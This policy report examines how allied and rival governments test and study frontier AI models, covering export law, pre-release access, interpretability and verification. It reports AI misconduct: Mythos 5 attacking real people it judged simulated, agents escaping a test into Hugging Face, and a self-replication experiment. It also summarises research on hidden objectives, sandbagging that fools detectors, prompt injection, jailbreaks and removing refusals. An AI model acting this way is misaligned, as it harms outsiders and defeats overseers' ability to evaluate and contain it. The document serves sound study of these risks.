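Allied governments can still test frontier models together. Export law interferes with this less than with most joint work because testers can send questions to a model without receiving its weights. Their main problem is getting access before a model's release. Britain's AISI depends on American developers to provide this access voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to delay it. The United States and China mostly test each other's models without cooperating.

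### How a joint evaluation works

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have to agree on the tasks before they can test together whether a new model can break into a company's network. That includes agreeing on the model's tools, its time limit, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. AISI also advises outside testers to settle which systems to test, when to do it and which risks to look for.

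Each institute then queries the model, which stays on the developer's servers. The testers' software passes the model's commands to a simulated network and sends back the results. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, helps partners run the same task in the same way. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that other national institutes already use Inspect.

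The scores are comparable only if the partners use the same settings. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, an institute that tries three times has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of seeing no success, while one that tries ten times has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of seeing at least one. The two institutes might therefore report opposite conclusions about whether the same model can do the task.

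Finally, the partners decide what to publish. They can usually release success rates, but they may have to withhold full records of successful attacks. Any records they withhold lose the protection that export law gives to published research.

In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### What the international network has tested

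The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from more countries. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates the network.

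The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it made up answers about a text it was given. The testers found that small differences in method could change the scores.

The second exercise was the ten-language test that found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 prompts translated into languages that included Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The exercise also showed that AI graders sometimes judged answers differently from human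 graders, which matters for joint work because partners have to rely on others to grade answers in languages they cannot read.

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. It covered fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The institutes took tasks from public benchmarks and ran them on both open-weight and closed models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The institutes sensibly focused on how to test agents rather than on ranking the models, since an agent may fail because the model is weak or because the testers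 gave it a badly designed tool.

It is unclear how much the United States contributed to this exercise. It is not among the nine participants AISI names, though that list may be incomplete. Japan AISI counts ten countries. The Australian account of the language exercise does not mention the United States either.

CAISI remains active in the network. It hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations. NIST (2026), its parent agency, said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The network has since published a document on best practice, which should make future scores easier to compare.

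These exercises used public tasks and mostly models that anyone could download, so they provide little evidence about whether ten governments could jointly test an unreleased model that is good at hacking. Such a test would need the consent of an American developer and probably of the US government.

### Britain's access in 2026

AISI gets unreleased models through its own arrangements with developers. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, and did so in three of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

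The June export order then temporarily cut AISI off from Mythos 5, and its access got worse again in September.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organizations had received access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes outside testing by METR, an American non-profit, of how far the model could speed up AI research. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September.

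On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) took this to mean that AISI would not test the three new models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

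On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but had not yet received responses from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report.

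AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI also seems to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before the model's release on November 9, because the system card appears to include a section on AISI's tests, judging by the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

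AISI used a new simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a model had to find its own way in.

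| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

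AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter on November 29, which the institute published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times quotes several passages in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

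The quoted passages are about the risks, not AISI's access to models. But a government that relies on this kind of advice needs its institute to have early access to new models, and Britain cannot yet guarantee that access.

### An informal request

The September restriction was a request from a White House office, not an export control. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait, and they could lawfully have said no. BIS did not send an is-informed letter, and no reported rule required either company to get a license before AISI could query a model.

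Refusing would still have been risky, because the June order had shown how quickly Commerce could act against a company. Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to comply and that neither company would comment. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access for domestic and international partners.

An informal request can be harder for a foreign tester to deal with than a license requirement. AISI had no license to apply for and no published text showing whether the request covered every new model or only the strongest ones. But the administration could reverse an informal request quickly, without rewriting any regulation.

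This weakens one proposal for protecting allied research, which is to negotiate a promise from the Commerce Department not to impose another order like the one in June. Britain could get that promise and still lose access because of an informal request from another part of the US government. A useful agreement would have to cover such requests as well as formal rules, and set how soon British testers could start after American ones.

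### Whether a second tester is worth having

A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to go first to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which could find weaknesses in American networks. But it justifies only letting American agencies start first. They could have several weeks with a model and still leave AISI the four days it needed in November.

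Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such restrictions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that light, a British-led network that needs early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

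AISI queries the models on the developers' servers, so a spy could not steal the weights from AISI. But a spy there could learn what an unreleased model can do and which jailbreaks work on it, which would be useful to a rival developer or a hacker. An American tester could leak the same information, though each additional organization that holds it adds some risk. Britain and the United States already share secret intelligence, so they have experience in managing this risk.

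Repeating a test costs little, which weakens another objection, that foreign testers repeat what CAISI and private groups such as METR already do. At the median price, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, whereas designing and building the network took five months. If the two governments want to save effort, they should divide the work of building tests and let both institutes run them. A second team may also notice mistakes in the first team's method, which are a real possibility because small differences in setup can change the scores.

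AISI may also be better at some of this work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models. Neither claim proves that CAISI would have missed any particular danger, but excluding AISI would deprive the United States of help from a capable institute that the British government pays for.

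Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to hand over a model offered only to American organizations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was.

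Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access by having it help build up British testing firms and do more research on topics such as verification, where it could be an honest broker because neither AI superpower controls it. This would give AISI useful work if it lost access again, but it would not replace a test like Zero Energy, which gave the British government its own evidence about a model that criminals might soon try to misuse.

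### Testing a rival's models without its help

Governments can test a rival's open-weight models without asking permission. AISI evaluated the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

CAISI published a broader evaluation of DeepSeek in autumn 2025. It compared three of the company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also reported large differences in security:

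- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of what CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

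Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, called the evaluation political and objected that it offered no evidence of spyware or backdoors. Lutnick's comments make CAISI look less neutral, but they do not invalidate its measurements. A better criticism is that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the results leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app. The results are therefore more informative for an American company that downloads the model than for someone using the app in Beijing. DeepSeek has also released newer models since the evaluation.

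Chinese institutes have tested American models too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk assessment of models from both countries. For each type of risk, it placed models in a green, yellow or red zone. Green meant routine precautions were enough, yellow that a model needed stronger safeguards and controlled use, and red that developers should suspend development or deployment. No model reached the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. None was yellow for hacking, but that result is out of date, given how the newest models performed on Zero Energy.

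In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the more dramatic claim that AI had crossed a "red line" for self-replication. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, software for running commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. But the weights were already on the computer and the models did not have to defeat serious security, so the experiment showed that they could copy files and start a program. Escaping from a well-defended data center would be much harder.

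The two sides do not have equal access, because the strongest American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. A Chinese institute that finds a way to query one of these models gets the public version, whose safeguards may block the questions that would reveal dangerous abilities. Unlike AISI, the institute cannot ask the developer to switch those safeguards off.

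One advantage of testing without cooperation is that the developer cannot delay the results or influence what the testers look for. But each government has reasons to publicize the other's failures, so outsiders may not believe either. The institutes could reduce this problem by publishing their settings and their less dangerous prompts. An institute in Beijing could then repeat CAISI's tests on the same DeepSeek weights and show where it got different answers, without a signed agreement.

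### What queries can and cannot reveal

Query access is good at showing that a model can do something, but less good at showing that it can't. After 12 successes in 12 runs, there is little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network like Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, but it might have with better tools or more time, and a criminal could try far more often than AISI did.

The answer also depends on which version of the model the developer provides. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and one with safeguards to measure how well the public is protected. They have to trust that the version they tested is close to the one the company later sells. They can check this by repeating harmless tasks after release, but the public model's safeguards will interfere with dangerous ones.

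A model may also behave differently because it treats the situation as a test. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the test a simulation. The incident is also a reason for partners in a joint evaluation to agree beforehand on who will contain the model and who will warn outsiders if it gets out.

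Queries are least useful for finding hidden behavior. If a model performs badly on purpose, its answers may look just like those of a weaker model. Adding more countries to the test would not help much in finding backdoors either, because the trigger can be any phrase in any language.

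## Can researchers in different countries study a model's internals together?

Researchers in different countries can study an open-weight model's internals together, usually without asking any government for permission. A team in Shanghai has studied the internals of an American model, and a team in London has studied those of a Chinese model. Outsiders need the developer's help to study closed models. Developers can help without handing over the weights, but the best-known trials of such methods used models that were already public.

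Internal access matters because some models conceal what they do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the hidden goal. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This comparison overstates the value of the weights alone, because the training data also helped the successful teams.

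Researchers with access to a model's internals can still fail to detect that it is underperforming on purpose. In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that did this and another tried to identify them. Querying the models didn't expose them because they imitated weaker models well. Simple detectors based on the models' activations were more promising, but the first team could fool those too.

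### From activations to behavior

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), wanted to know why models make up facts about people who don't exist. Ferrando worked in Barcelona and Obeso in Zurich, and they mainly studied Google's open-weight Gemma 2. Their method has four steps:

1. Record activations. Researchers run text through the model and save the values it computes at one layer. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, that is 3,584 numbers for each token.
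2. Train a sparse autoencoder. This small network rebuilds each recorded list of numbers, *x*, by adding up a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature is a fixed direction *d*, with a strength *f* that is usually zero, so *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt numbers and the use of many features at once. Ferrando and colleagues could skip this step because the Gemma Scope project had already published suitable autoencoders.
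3. Label the features. Researchers look at which texts make a feature active. Some features were active when Gemma recognized a film, city or athlete, and others when it did not.
4. Change a feature and watch the behavior. Researchers add a multiple of *d* to the activations while the model is answering. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma decline questions about real people. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about fictional ones.

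The last step is the most informative, because a label only describes a correlation. Recording and changing activations both require access to the model's internals. The other two steps could in principle happen anywhere, but Gemma Scope saved more than 20 million gigabytes of activations, so it is far easier to train the autoencoders where the model runs.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simpler detector was better than sparse autoencoders at recognizing harmful requests, and gave its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

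### What open weights already allow

Research on model internals crosses borders in both directions. For *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), researchers mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and published them. American researchers can therefore use these Chinese tools to study an American model.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, working partly at Imperial College London, studied Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Earlier research had found that training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found a single direction in the activations of one misbehaving version of Qwen. Removing that direction greatly reduced the bad behavior, even in versions they had trained on different data. Safety teams could look for similar directions in other models.

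Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, a group with members in Oxford and Buenos Aires, found directions that made smaller versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 more or less likely to abandon a line of reasoning and try another. The American company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter model and found features for similar behavior.

These teams used publicly available weights and published their findings, so the American exclusion for published information covers most of what they exchanged. But open weights also let attackers cheaply disable a model's refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that erasing one direction from their internal activations stopped 13 open models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma, from refusing most harmful requests.

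Researchers outside China increasingly depend on Chinese developers for open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8.

### What an older model can show

Open models are not far behind closed ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. These two comparisons give the gap of four to seven months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a similar gap of 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks leading models can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months.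 On those figures, the best open model can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed one.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. A later evaluation of Kimi K3, published by NIST, suggests they partly have. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. With so few attempts, the two could be equally good at the task, but the best closed models had by then succeeded in six and seven of ten.

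For many safety questions, a delay of half a year hardly matters. Researchers can use an older model to study how refusal works, why narrow training has broad effects, or whether a method for detecting lies works at all. If a finding holds for Qwen, Llama and Gemma, they can probably learn something from it about a closed model too.

Other questions are about abilities that no open model has yet. Mythos 5 attacked real people after persuading itself that they were simulated. An older model may not be capable enough to get into that situation, or may reason differently if it does. Open models may catch up months later, but developers and governments have to decide about the frontier model now. AISI's estimate of the delay covers only hacking, so open models could take longer to catch up in other abilities.

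For some questions, researchers also can't substitute another model, however capable it is. A backdoor or a hidden goal belongs to one particular set of weights, so the London and Beijing researchers would have to examine Fable 5 to find out whether it has a backdoor.

### Visiting the developer

The simplest way for researchers in different countries to study a model's internals together is to travel to where the model is kept. For example, a researcher from London could work on the developer's computers in the United States, without internet access or a way to copy files, and take home only notes that the developer has checked.

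No general rule currently controls closed weights, so a civilian researcher from London or Beijing would probably not need a license for such a visit. A visitor who works for an organization on the Entity List might need one, and BIS could send a letter requiring one for every foreigner, as it did in June 2026.

Software companies have made similar arrangements with wary governments. Microsoft opened a center in Beijing in 2016 where Chinese officials could inspect its source code without taking it away. Huawei funded a center in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its equipment for the British government. In 2018 the board overseeing the Banbury center reported that it still could not confirm that Huawei's products ran the same code the staff had inspected. Visiting AI researchers would have the same problem confirming that the model they inspected was the one the public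 uses, though they could ask both models the same questions and compare the answers.

Visitors can remember how a developer built a model and what its engineers said in casual conversation, even though they can't memorize the model's weights. American officials would worry about this if a visitor came from Beijing, and a developer might worry about it if a visitor from London could later join a competitor.

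### Running an experiment remotely

A researcher can also send the experiment instead of traveling. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in Boston, has run experiments this way on large open models such as Llama 3.1 405B. The researcher writes a program specifying which activations to read or change. Software called NNsight sends these instructions to a server where the model is already running, and the server returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

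This shows that remote interpretability works technically, but not that the system can protect a secret model, because anyone can download Llama. The developer of a closed model would have to limit what the server returns. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A dishonest researcher who disguised the weights as results and took out 1 gigabyte a day would need nearly three years to copy them all. At 10 megabytes a day, it would take more than 270 years, and a table of feature strengths would still fit easily within that limit.

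Parts of a model's weights are harder to protect than the full set. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of each of two small OpenAI models through the company's ordinary API, for less than $20. A researcher with access to activations would start with much more information than they had.

Researchers in one country send code to colleagues in another, who run it and send back the results. Summary statistics that the team is free to publish should qualify as fundamental research, but it is less clear that raw activations would.

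### Keeping both the model and the test secret

Neither of these methods protects the researcher's secrets from the developer, which matters if AISI wants to test a model with questions about biological weapons. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, or "enclave", that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded. The developer and the tester both check this statement, then send the enclave the keys to their encrypted files. The program decrypts the model and the test there, runs them and releases only the agreed result.

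OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI on an Nvidia H100. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for a secret one. The trial showed that the procedure works, but not that it would withstand a government trying to steal a frontier model.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that cost under $1,000. They tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their statements. With those keys, they could make an unprotected Nvidia chip appear to be protected. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so neither partner should host it without the other's supervision.

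A British tester can comply with export law most easily by sending the encrypted test to a server in the United States. Moving encrypted weights to London is not an export, but decrypting them there may be, even inside an enclave. Beijing would be a much worse place for the server, because American law requires a license to send an H100 to China and does not exempt encrypted files stored there.

China might not trust the hardware. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. An enclave requires trust in American chip companies instead of the other government, which is a bigger concession for China than for Britain.

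Enclaves are also poorly suited to exploratory research. An evaluator can agree in advance on which score to report, but someone studying a model's internals often doesn't know what to look for until they have seen the first results. Answering each new question releases a little more information.

### If governments restricted open weights

A ban on new open-weight releases would not remove the existing models, because developers cannot recall weights after release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Researchers could keep studying these models, but they would soon be out of date. If new releases stopped and closed models kept improving, a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models would grow to 16 to 19 months after a year. The loss would be worse for the Boston and Beijing researchers, because they have no other easy way to study the internals of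 the same recent model.

Yet there are serious reasons for restrictions. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests on the two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again. Developers of open models also cannot monitor users or ban those who misuse the model.

In Washington, the debate is mostly about Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that by August, some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on them in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that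 by mid-October, the United States had not put any of the Chinese models' developers on the Entity List over distillation.

Congress has several ideas:

- A September bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
- A Senate draft from the same month would let the government block unsafe models, as described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. For an open model, this would help only if officials acted before the release.
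- In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are in use, and penalizing illicit distillation.

The House report warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That is a good reason to study the models' internals, which American researchers can do only if they can still get the weights.

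The effect on research would depend on the measure. Putting Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, on the Entity List would restrict what Americans could send the company, but would not in itself stop them from downloading its model. Treasury sanctions could end joint projects with Moonshot but might not forbid downloads, because US sanctions law exempts some published information. Export controls on American open models would do more damage. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. Researchers abroad would then rely even more on Chinese models.

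Beijing is also considering whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials discussed possible limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for open source but also for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided how to balance these goals.

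On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. Foreigners could still query restricted models, because the draft does not treat this as a technology export. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June.

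The draft would not control technology that is already public. A developer that wanted to publish a restricted model would get an automatic license, normally as soon as it reported the release. A Chinese institute exporting technology for joint research that uses foreign resources would also get an automatic license. This could cover a Beijing team studying a restricted model on computers in London.

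But the draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Automatic licensing also gives officials a process they could later use to refuse exports. Until the new catalogue takes effect, China's commerce ministry requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered within a week and received permission to release models openly, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

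## Should rival states work on AI safety together while the chip controls last?

American and Chinese researchers can lawfully do a fair amount of safety work together, but their governments may not want them to. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues concluded that the risk to a state of working on AI safety with a rival depends on the subject, and that verification research and shared protocols are the safest choices.

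### What a state risks

They describe four ways in which joint work could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model better behaved but also more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up, because the country that is behind may learn more from a joint project than the leader does.
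- It could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Researchers who want to know whether a model could bring down a power grid have to know where the grid is weak.
- It could give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing borrowed computing power.

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks. Here, "protocols" means agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents, and "infrastructure" means shared tools and computers.

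| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Secrets exposed | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

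Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because writing them mostly involves organizing shared knowledge and doesn't require access to a model. Verification is also suitable because it confirms a claim that a state has already made, so the two sides can agree beforehand on what an inspector may find out. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

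The main danger in verification research is that a partner might build a hidden flaw into the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and none is worse than "moderate", so small differences between areas mean little. The researchers did not rate interpretability, and they did not compare the benefits of working in each area. A government that relied only on the table would therefore choose the least dangerous work, which might also be the least useful. Two of the researchers worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, so they probably started out sympathetic to cooperation.

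### Testing the ranking

Bucknall and colleagues recommend protocols that include rules for reporting AI incidents. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to be reported, and who tells whom. They could write these rules without revealing anything secret.

The "minimal" rating is right for writing the rules on warnings but too optimistic for actually sending one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. The most useful warning to Beijing would have explained how the agents got out and which weaknesses they exploited, but a hacker would want the same information.

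Joint tests for dangerous capabilities are a much less favorable case. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to get better answers. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models. A team that shared its best techniques with a rival might improve the rival's models. A joint test on biological weapons would also require specialists to share what they know about making them, and "moderate" seems too low a rating for that risk.

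But some evaluations carry almost none of this risk, such as the Chinese version of AILuminate and Singapore's tests for cultural bias. The risk therefore depends more on the topic of the research than on its type.

The restrictions in export law also don't match Bucknall and colleagues' ranking of research areas by risk. They consider evaluations one of the riskier areas, but partners can freely exchange a public benchmark. Verification is safer by their criteria, yet an American needs a license to send a single H100 to Beijing for an experiment.

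### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Verification researchers are trying to work out how rivals can check that each is keeping an agreement without either exposing its secrets, a problem the United States and the Soviet Union once faced with nuclear weapons. In 1988, American scientists used equipment they brought to Kazakhstan to measure a Soviet nuclear explosion there, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. This Joint Verification Experiment took place during COCOM's embargo and helped bring a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests into force in 1990.

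Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than a certain number of operations. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way of checking such a limit. It would work roughly like this:

1. The two states keep a register of AI chips and their owners, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Each chip keeps a log. While it trains a model, its built-in software occasionally records a "hash" of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short number calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but an inspector cannot work backward from the hash to the weights.
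3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs. If 1,000 of a data center's 10,000 chips took part in a hidden run, a sample of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one of them.
5. The developer has to account for the hashes. It produces saved weights that match them, then repeats short stretches of training to show that the declared code and data lead to those weights. Chips introduce tiny rounding differences, so the result has to be very close but not identical.

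The last step should happen on a computer that both states trust. The inspectors would learn whether the developer's account was true and how much computing the run took, without taking away the weights or the data.

This is still a proposal, and a determined state could try to defeat it by tampering with the chips' software or hiding chips from the register. A limit on operations would also miss developers efficient enough to stay under it, as the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold would have.

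Under export controls, researchers can still publish the mathematics and the log format, and anyone in Beijing can then use them. Writing software for a particular chip is harder, because engineers may need unpublished details of how the chip works, and an American company might need a license to share those with Chinese engineers. Each country could write the software for its own chips to a published standard, but the other would then have to check it. The shared computer also needs chips similar to those that trained the model, and these would be much easier to install in Britain or Switzerland than in Beijing.

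The register is probably the hardest part. US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. To complete the register, Beijing would have to tell Washington about chips that reached China in violation of American law. Washington could promise not to punish the owners of declared chips, but critics would call that an amnesty for smugglers. But the controls also help, because American officials already learn from license applications where many of the most powerful chips are going.

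### The arguments for and against

Supporters of cooperation point out that an accident in one country can hurt people in another. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a hospital in Shanghai.

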